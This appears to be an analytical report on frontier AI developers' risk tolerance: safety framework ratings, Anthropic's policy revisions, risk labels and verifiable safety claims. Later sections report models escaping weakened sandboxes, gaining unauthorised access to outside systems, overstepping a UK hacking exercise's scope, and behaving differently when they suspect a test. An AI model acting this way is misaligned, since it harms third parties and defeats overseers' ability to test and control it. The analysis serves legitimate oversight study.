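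Koessler and colleagues gave the first full account of this gap in 2024. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They proposed that companies first set a limit on risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and place the capability threshold where the risk would otherwise exceed the limit. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

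Koessler and colleagues did not want companies to rely on risk limits alone. There is little data on past incidents, so estimates of the risk are unreliable. Other industries don't offer an obvious number to copy either, since their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies keep making decisions mainly with capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably, and use risk limits to help set those thresholds.

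### Ratings of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) checked whether companies had set any such limits. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it partially with few details, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

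| Company | Score for defining its risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 13% | 16% |
| The other nine, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Below 10% | 8% to 34% |

OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, nor did anyone else. A risk limit needs both a severity and a probability, since a 1 in 10 chance of thousands of deaths is a far greater risk than a 1 in 10 million chance.

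Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which amounts to asking the public or a regulator.

The ratings have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged documents, so a company with careful practices and a vague framework would score badly. They also used a deliberately demanding benchmark, which came from an earlier proposal led by one of their co-authors. Raters also disagree. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The documents are still the right evidence on risk tolerance, because nobody outside a company can object to a limit that the company has not disclosed.

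Developers can also remove thresholds they have published. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but the company gave no clear justification for the change.

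### Who should decide

Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies setting these limits at all. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts set the limits for earlier dangerous technologies such as nuclear power. Governments have not done so for AI, and developers have set the limits themselves. When the same people estimate a risk and decide whether it is acceptable, the public's values cannot influence the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of "safety revisionism", which is using the terms of safety engineering while weakening their meaning.

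Their best example is the "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first. Under one common standard, for instance, the strictest class of safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the safety case has to show that the system meets this target. Google DeepMind's framework reversed this order by describing a target based on a safety case. If a developer derives the target from its own argument that the system is safe, the system can hardly miss it.

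The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers and then training it not to give them. This is useful, but it cannot show that a system is safe for a specific job, such as helping to select military targets.

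The frameworks support the charge that companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule that its leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Anthropic gave final authority to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework.

Democratic bodies have delegated the choice of risk limits to AI companies more than companies have taken it from them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments declared that they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, and 16 companies promised to set their own. California has since required large developers to publish frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which largely leaves the choice of limit to the company and gives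 it a reason to promise less.

Khlaaf and Myers West complained that developers promised to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it. OpenAI and xAI have given figures for severity, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a description that readers could interpret in many ways.

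Their claim that developers use a race with China to excuse higher risk is only partly right. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development should not stop, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also calls for laws that would slow development, including in the United States. He maintains that careful developers can make the risks "very small", which is not a limit anyone could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts such optimism more than he argues for it.

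In reply to the complaint about terminology, developers can point out that a shutdown valve has one job while a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and that nobody can measure the failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic therefore asks developers to make "a strong argument" for safety rather than meet a fixed numerical target. It admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and concludes that third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate.

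Anthropic and its critics largely agree about who should decide what risk is acceptable, but disagree about what a company may do in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West are most persuasive on military systems and critical infrastructure, where the use and setting are known and there are established safety standards. Their approach would leave the developer of a chatbot released to everyone with no accepted target until governments set one.

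### Risk measured against competitors

Several companies' risk limits depend on what their rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest provisions, reserving the right to lower their safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without comparable protection. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon had weaker or less direct provisions.

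The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second company's safeguards may prevent very little, and the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere. Safeguards also take time and can put a careful company at a disadvantage, although no framework gives this as a reason.

To apply the reasoning, a company has to know that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching those safeguards would not noticeably raise the total risk. In May 2025, Anthropic could not be certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it has much less information about other companies' models.

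Even with perfect information, dropping safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected model keeps the total risk of misuse level only if attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination. Suppose 100 people a year want to build a weapon, and only 60 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards, it gives the other 40 help they would not have had.

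The argument works even less well for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, the number of victims grows with the number of users, whatever other chatbots do. The argument has the same problem with loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double the risk from one.

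Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose companies make ten successive releases, each raising the total risk by 5% over the previous level, and every company judges its own increase minor.

| Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |

The total is 63% instead of 50% because each increase applies to a level that earlier releases have already raised (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. One remedy is to measure each increase from a fixed baseline. A company that refused to let risk rise more than 10% above the starting level would object to the second release, which would bring the increase to 10.25%. Anthropic now uses a similar baseline for one danger when it asks whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts in a world that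 had only the best AI models of 2023.

Standards could also fall suddenly if one company abandoned its safeguards and the others followed. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to. OpenAI's framework contains some protection against this. Before lowering its own safeguards in response to a rival, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival, but this would not require much if the rival had almost no safeguards.

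This reasoning is rare in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. The French transport rule, by contrast, requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones.

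A company that used one of these provisions would be accepting a higher total risk without having reduced the risk, which is a tolerance shift. So far, the evidence shows only that companies have allowed themselves to do this. Williams and colleagues do not report any company lowering its safeguards on these grounds.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest of the frameworks and has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI is the research centre where Koessler, Williams and their co-authors worked.

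| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commitment to pause, which Anthropic might loosen only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Freedom to lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones; testing every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
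| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must be able to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unilateral commitment to pause removed; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals added |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and others were small. Anthropic (2026) publishes notes on each revision. In 2024, it admitted in these notes that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it was activating ASL-3. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic may have been correcting an unrealistic requirement,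 but the change also made the standard easier to meet shortly before it applied.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded hardly anyone.

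Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its later requirements on its own. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, relies mainly on the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. The earlier provision on competitors was similar but covered only an exception, whereas this argument shapes the whole policy. The previous policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. The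 new one starts from the combined risk from all developers.

The policy now sets out both what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". These plans and recommendations differ most for the more advanced dangers. For a model that could replace one of the world's few leading weapons specialists, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. It recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry, which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

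Anthropic has described the safeguards it thinks low risk requires, but declined to promise that it will adopt them if other developers do not. This is the clearest sign of rising tolerance for risk in any of these frameworks. It differs from the deceptive cases in other industries because Anthropic disclosed the gap between those safeguards and its commitments, and argued for it. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with the unexplained changes that other companies made. Outsiders can criticise the decision because it is public, but no one outside the company gains the power to refuse it.

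Anthropic's risk reports are also meant to explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This test can justify almost any level of risk if the expected benefits are large enough, and a company that expects AI to cure major diseases will expect very large benefits. It also matters whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefits, as in Fischhoff's example of the chemical plant's neighbours.

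The public gets more information in exchange for the old commitment. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review some of these reports. It also publicly grades itself on a list of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past Anthropic's own filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was demanding and its result measurable, but a company that chooses its own goals can avoid the ones it expects to miss.

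Anthropic's old policy probably reduced actual risk. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If Anthropic developed those filters because it was required to, replacing requirements with goals could slow the next safeguards. Anthropic expects public goals to create the same pressure, and the early results are encouraging, but it has not yet had to choose between meeting a goal and releasing an important model.

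### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not mention marginal risk relative to competitors. The company added a provision on this in April 2025. The first version committed the company to work on finding new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

Google DeepMind introduced a similar idea in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted them. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but still allowed itself to weaken security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Stelling and colleagues describe the September version as the first to let comparisons with competitors justify releasing a model, while Williams and colleagues trace the general idea to February. They may differ because Stelling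 and colleagues count only provisions about release, while Williams and colleagues count all provisions about safeguards.

The September version was also less precise. One threshold had included the example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace, but the new text referred only to "historical rates". Vaguer wording lets the company set the limit later, when it may have a finished model waiting for release, though it does not necessarily raise the limit. However, Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of danger the raters looked for, including harmful manipulation.

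### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic held back a valuable product. It would have had little reason to do this if companies wrote frameworks only to make people comfortable with risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

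A six-week delay by Anthropic may have little effect on the world, since Anthropic itself argues that the least careful developers set the pace when a careful one stops. But a delay can be a major setback for a company even if it hardly changes when the industry reaches a dangerous capability, and Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its own model safer.

It is hard to tell how much the delay cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news and that the announcement followed mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought a safer model would be worth more. If so, the delay was less of a sacrifice but could still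 reduce risk just as much.

The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so the company was still willing to hold back without that commitment. In April it had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause. Under the 2023 policy, however, outsiders could read in advance what was supposed to trigger a pause. In November they learned of the delay from the chief executive's essay, and Anthropic alone will decide whether it has made enough progress by January to go ahead.

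## How frontier AI developers describe risk to the public

Most people will never read a developer's safety framework. They are more likely to learn how the developer sees risk through its blog posts, launch announcements and interviews, or through news stories about them.

### Seventy-five company documents

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety on their websites. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and used 25 results per company, leaving out marketing and material by outside authors. The 75 documents, all collected by July 2025, were mostly policy updates (38) or opinion pieces (28).

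Two of the researchers separately tested a set of labels, such as "developer responsibility" and "metaphors", on the same documents and revised the labels until they were clear. One of them then labeled the whole collection. They looked for omissions and unstated assumptions as well as explicit statements.

The companies presented safety as a shared responsibility. Anthropic wrote that it could not do the work alone, OpenAI called for collaboration with policymakers, and Google wanted guidance from governments and warned users not to trust a system too much. De and colleagues distinguish this kind of responsibility from accountability, the duty to answer for harm that has already happened. The documents were vague about who would face consequences when a model hurt someone.

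Describing responsibility as shared is partly accurate, since users can misuse a model and only governments can pass laws. Although a blog post is an unusual place to settle legal liability, Google did discuss it and advised governments to be cautious about changing the rules. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

The documents also described safety as ongoing work. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it released its systems gradually and improved them as it learned from their use. Lab testing has limits for most complicated products. Drug companies also keep monitoring their medicines after they go on sale, but they must first convince a regulator that the medicines are safe enough to sell. If safety is only a process, a developer never has to show that its product meets a standard.

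Finally, the companies compared AI with older technologies. Anthropic likened tests of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. Google discussed genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and treaties on outer space. De and colleagues think such comparisons make the companies seem to be continuing earlier successes in controlling risk. Aviation and nuclear power have outside regulators that set numerical limits, so the comparison could give AI companies credit for controls they do not have. It could also work against the companies by leading readers to ask why AI models don't need a certificate before release, as aircraft do before carrying passengers.

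De and colleagues cannot tell which effect is more common, because they studied texts and not readers. A passage they found reassuring might alarm other people or fail to interest them. They acknowledge that their method depends on interpretation and suggest surveys and experiments to find out how audiences respond. Their search terms also made some themes likely to appear, since searching for "responsibility" finds documents that discuss it. Explicit risk comparisons had only weak effects in most experiments, so there is little reason to assume that subtler wording has strong effects.

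### From "very low" to "low"

Developers make more specific claims in system cards, where they report a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Both cover alignment risk, the danger that a model will cause harm by acting in ways its developers and users did not intend.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that such behaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By spring 2026, Anthropic described the risk from a newer model as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) used nearly the same phrase, and so did the July card for Claude Opus 5, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*.

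These phrases show the direction of change but not its size. If "very low" covered everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the risk could rise a hundredfold without a change of label. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 called the risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Without a definition of either term, an outsider could not have worked out which was right.

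The uncertainty grows when an argument combines several such phrases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%, or 50 times lower. Both readings fit the wording, but many people who would accept the lower risk would refuse the higher one.

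In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, a second rating also got worse after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months. In September's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was less certain about alignment risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

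Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low", which a company that chose its labels only to reassure people would not have done. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic still released new models after raising the rating. It has not published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was always willing to release a model with "low" risk or became more tolerant when the rating rose.

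Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He wants the company to state what result would have changed its decision.

### Fewer sandbox escapes

In one test of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a model, to see whether the model would take advantage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, presents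 these results simply as progress.

Mythos 5.2's breach rate is 92% lower than Mythos 5's, which is strong evidence of better behaviour in this test. It is only 0.2 percentage points lower than Opus 5.5's, which would mean 31 breaches rather than 33 in 1,000 scenarios. That difference could easily be due to chance. The first comparison is relevant to a customer replacing Mythos 5, but a customer choosing between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has no reason to expect fewer escapes from either.

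Although 3.1% is an absolute rate for the test, the absolute risk to the public also depends on how often the model works in a faulty sandbox, how often a breach leads to harm, and how bad the harm is. Suppose Mythos 5 encountered 1,000 faulty sandboxes a year and breached 390 of them. If Mythos 5.2 became popular enough to encounter 12,600 a year, it would also breach about 390 at the 3.1% rate.

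Counts of real incidents don't provide the missing number either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and the model went beyond the exercise's scope, taking actions that affected real people and organisations.

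| What counts as an incident | Incidents | Searched or tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access found in Anthropic's widest search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Unauthorised access found in its first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Unsanctioned actions in the British exercise | 9 | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |

The widest search included huge numbers of transcripts in which the model probably had no internet access and so could not have broken into anything. The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, but it missed some. The British exercise involved a single hacking task. All the incidents occurred with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so none of the rates applies to ordinary use. Because each rate is arithmetically correct, a company could still choose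 whichever one suited its message.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal states to look for suspicions the model did not express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour,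 or in which direction.

Test recognition could have a small or very large effect on the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 43% of scenarios and always behaved well when it did. Its breach rate in the other 57% would then be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%. If it recognised the test in 90% of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5.

Test awareness could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the four incidents with the outside partner's tests, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic could help readers by publishing separate breach rates for scenarios where the model appeared to suspect a test and scenarios where it did not.

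### Safety-washing

Critics sometimes call reassuring statements by AI companies safety-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing. It means presenting a product as safer, or a company as more committed to safety, than it really is. For example, a company might feature its safety team in publicity but give the team little power.

Safety-washing misleads people, whereas a tolerance shift can come from an honest argument. People who accept a product because safety-washing made it look less dangerous have not become more tolerant of risk. Proving safety-washing requires comparing a company's claims with its conduct, while proving a tolerance shift requires measuring how much risk the audience will accept.

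One of Anthropic's November claims shows how hard the first comparison can be. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, the filters on Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop could come entirely from fewer false alarms, which would benefit everyone, but the claim is misleading if the new filters also let more dangerous requests through. To tell which is true, a reader would need to know what share of dangerous requests each version caught.

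### Executives who warn of catastrophe

AI company executives keep frightening the public about AI, which is strange if the companies want to calm the public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Purdue never gave a comparable warning about OxyContin. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

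The simplest explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. If so, they want people to take the danger seriously and governments to act, and their warnings should make the public less willing to accept risk. Anthropic's delay of its next model and its support for laws that would slow AI development fit this explanation. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read alarming articles became more negative about AI, but the experiment did not test executives' statements.

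Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, thinks the warnings promote the industry. He argues that they divert attention from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and imply that only the companies can control what they have built. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed observed one. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

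This would be an unusual tolerance shift, because a deepfake seems trivial when compared with extinction. It could also benefit a company that warns of catastrophe from AI in general while rating its own model's risk as "low". But Kayser-Bril infers the motive from what the companies stood to gain and from the timing of events. He has no internal documents like the ones that exposed Purdue, and no evidence that the warnings made anyone more tolerant of existing harms. An executive might also sincerely sign a call for a joint moratorium and still refuse to stop alone.

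A third possibility is habituation. People may be horrified when they first hear that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. After hearing it for several years, while using chatbots mostly for tasks like writing emails, they may regard 10% as a normal risk for a new technology. This could happen whether the warnings are sincere or cynical.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
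|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning that lowers tolerance | Private documents that match the public warnings; people who accept less risk after hearing them | Some costly restraint by Anthropic; no measurement of accepted risk |
| Promotion through danger | Private documents that treat warnings as a sales or lobbying tool; people who mind existing harms less after hearing them | The timing of political events |
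| Habituation | People who accept higher probabilities of catastrophe after months of repeated warnings | Polls on concern, but none that tracks accepted risk |

The nearest evidence is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to action, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and the study's aim was to find out how to mobilise the public.

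The result casts some doubt on the idea that executives' warnings make the public demand more caution. It also suggests that these warnings are a poor way to distract the public, though they might still distract politicians. It cannot confirm habituation, because a message can fail the first time people hear it. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that in various polls about 60% of people have consistently said they are concerned about losing control of AI. This steady concern does not rule out habituation, because people who have grown used to a risk might still tell a pollster that it concerns them.

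A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive executives' warnings, neutral news about AI or nothing each week for several months. Before and after, the researchers would ask everyone how likely they thought a catastrophe was, what probability of one they would accept in return for stated benefits, and how much they minded harms such as deepfakes. Comparing the groups would separate the warnings' effects on each of these. The experiment would not reveal the executives' motives, and internal emails exposed by a lawsuit would be more useful for that.

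In August 2026, Dario Amodei responded to the complaint that such warnings had turned people against AI. He agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem, but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and said this distrust went back decades. He doubted that cheerful marketing would help, since people now regard promises to cure cancer as a cliché or a deception, but he argued that actually curing cancer would. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the large benefits they had promised.

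Amodei may be right about the long decline in trust, but that decline doesn't explain why concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. The extinction statement and heavy news coverage of ChatGPT both appeared during those months, so polls cannot show how much each contributed. His remedy could produce a legitimate tolerance shift, but a cure for cancer would not make a catastrophe less likely.

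### A risk statement, rewritten

In its September system card, Anthropic wrote of alignment risk, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low," and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. This is more candid than most corporate statements about risk, but readers still cannot tell how likely the harm is or who decided that it was acceptable. Anthropic could have written a fuller statement with what it knew at the time.

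Anthropic says there is a "low" risk that Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 will help cause a catastrophe by acting in ways nobody intended. It has no reliable estimate of the probability and has set no maximum it would accept. In June it rated the same risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". It raised the rating because its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, and because Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. Anthropic has not yet finished its own assessment of the British test. Its models sometimes suspect they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. A catastrophe could harm anyone, including people who never use Claude, but under Anthropic's policy its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable.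 No regulator had to approve their decision.

The second sentence applies only if Anthropic has no estimate it trusts. If it has one, it should publish it with a range, even a very wide one. Anthropic's assessment has become less favourable since it rated Mythos 5, but this does not show that the new models are more dangerous, because Anthropic might have given Mythos 5 a worse rating in June if it had known about the incidents.

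Anthropic could object that this version sounds more frightening than the evidence justifies because it omits the long technical argument supporting the word "low". A link to the argument would partly answer that objection. Readers might still find the missing probability alarming, but they would know it was missing when deciding how much weight to give "low".

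## Checks on safety claims that companies publish themselves

An outsider can check a safety claim only if some possible result would show it to be false. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI developers rarely make such claims. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, but the essay gives only her own views. She finds companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI far too vague to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk.

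Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to rely on auditors who verify what companies say. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass. She first wants much more evidence, both from companies and from outsiders who investigate open questions as scientists would. She wants them to publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who gain little from faster AI could help to set standards.

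This argument concerns loss of control, where the science is least developed. A company could already make precise claims about more ordinary failures if it wanted outsiders to check them.

### What a checkable claim contains

A checkable claim names a harm and gives a number or an upper limit for it. It also states the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it, and the result that would refute it. The made-up example below is about a model that does programming work for customers.

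| Part of the claim | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unsafe actions | Deleting a customer's files without permission |
| Number or limit | Very unlikely | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Conditions | Normal use | The released model with its usual safeguards, on tasks drawn at random from last month's work |
| Evidence | Extensive testing | 3,000 such tasks without a deletion, with records that outsiders can inspect |
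| What would refute it | Not stated | Seven or more deletions when an outsider runs another 3,000 tasks |

Seven is a reasonable cut-off because a model that fails 1 in 1,000 tasks on average would fail seven or more out of 3,000 only about 3% of the time.

The 3,000 clean trials show only that the model deletes files in at most about 1 in 1,000 trials (3 ÷ 3,000), at 95% confidence, by the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. A widely used model can stay within that limit and still delete files many times.

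| Trials without a failure | Limit supported at 95% confidence | Failures in 10 million tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each 30 times. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the company has in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100.

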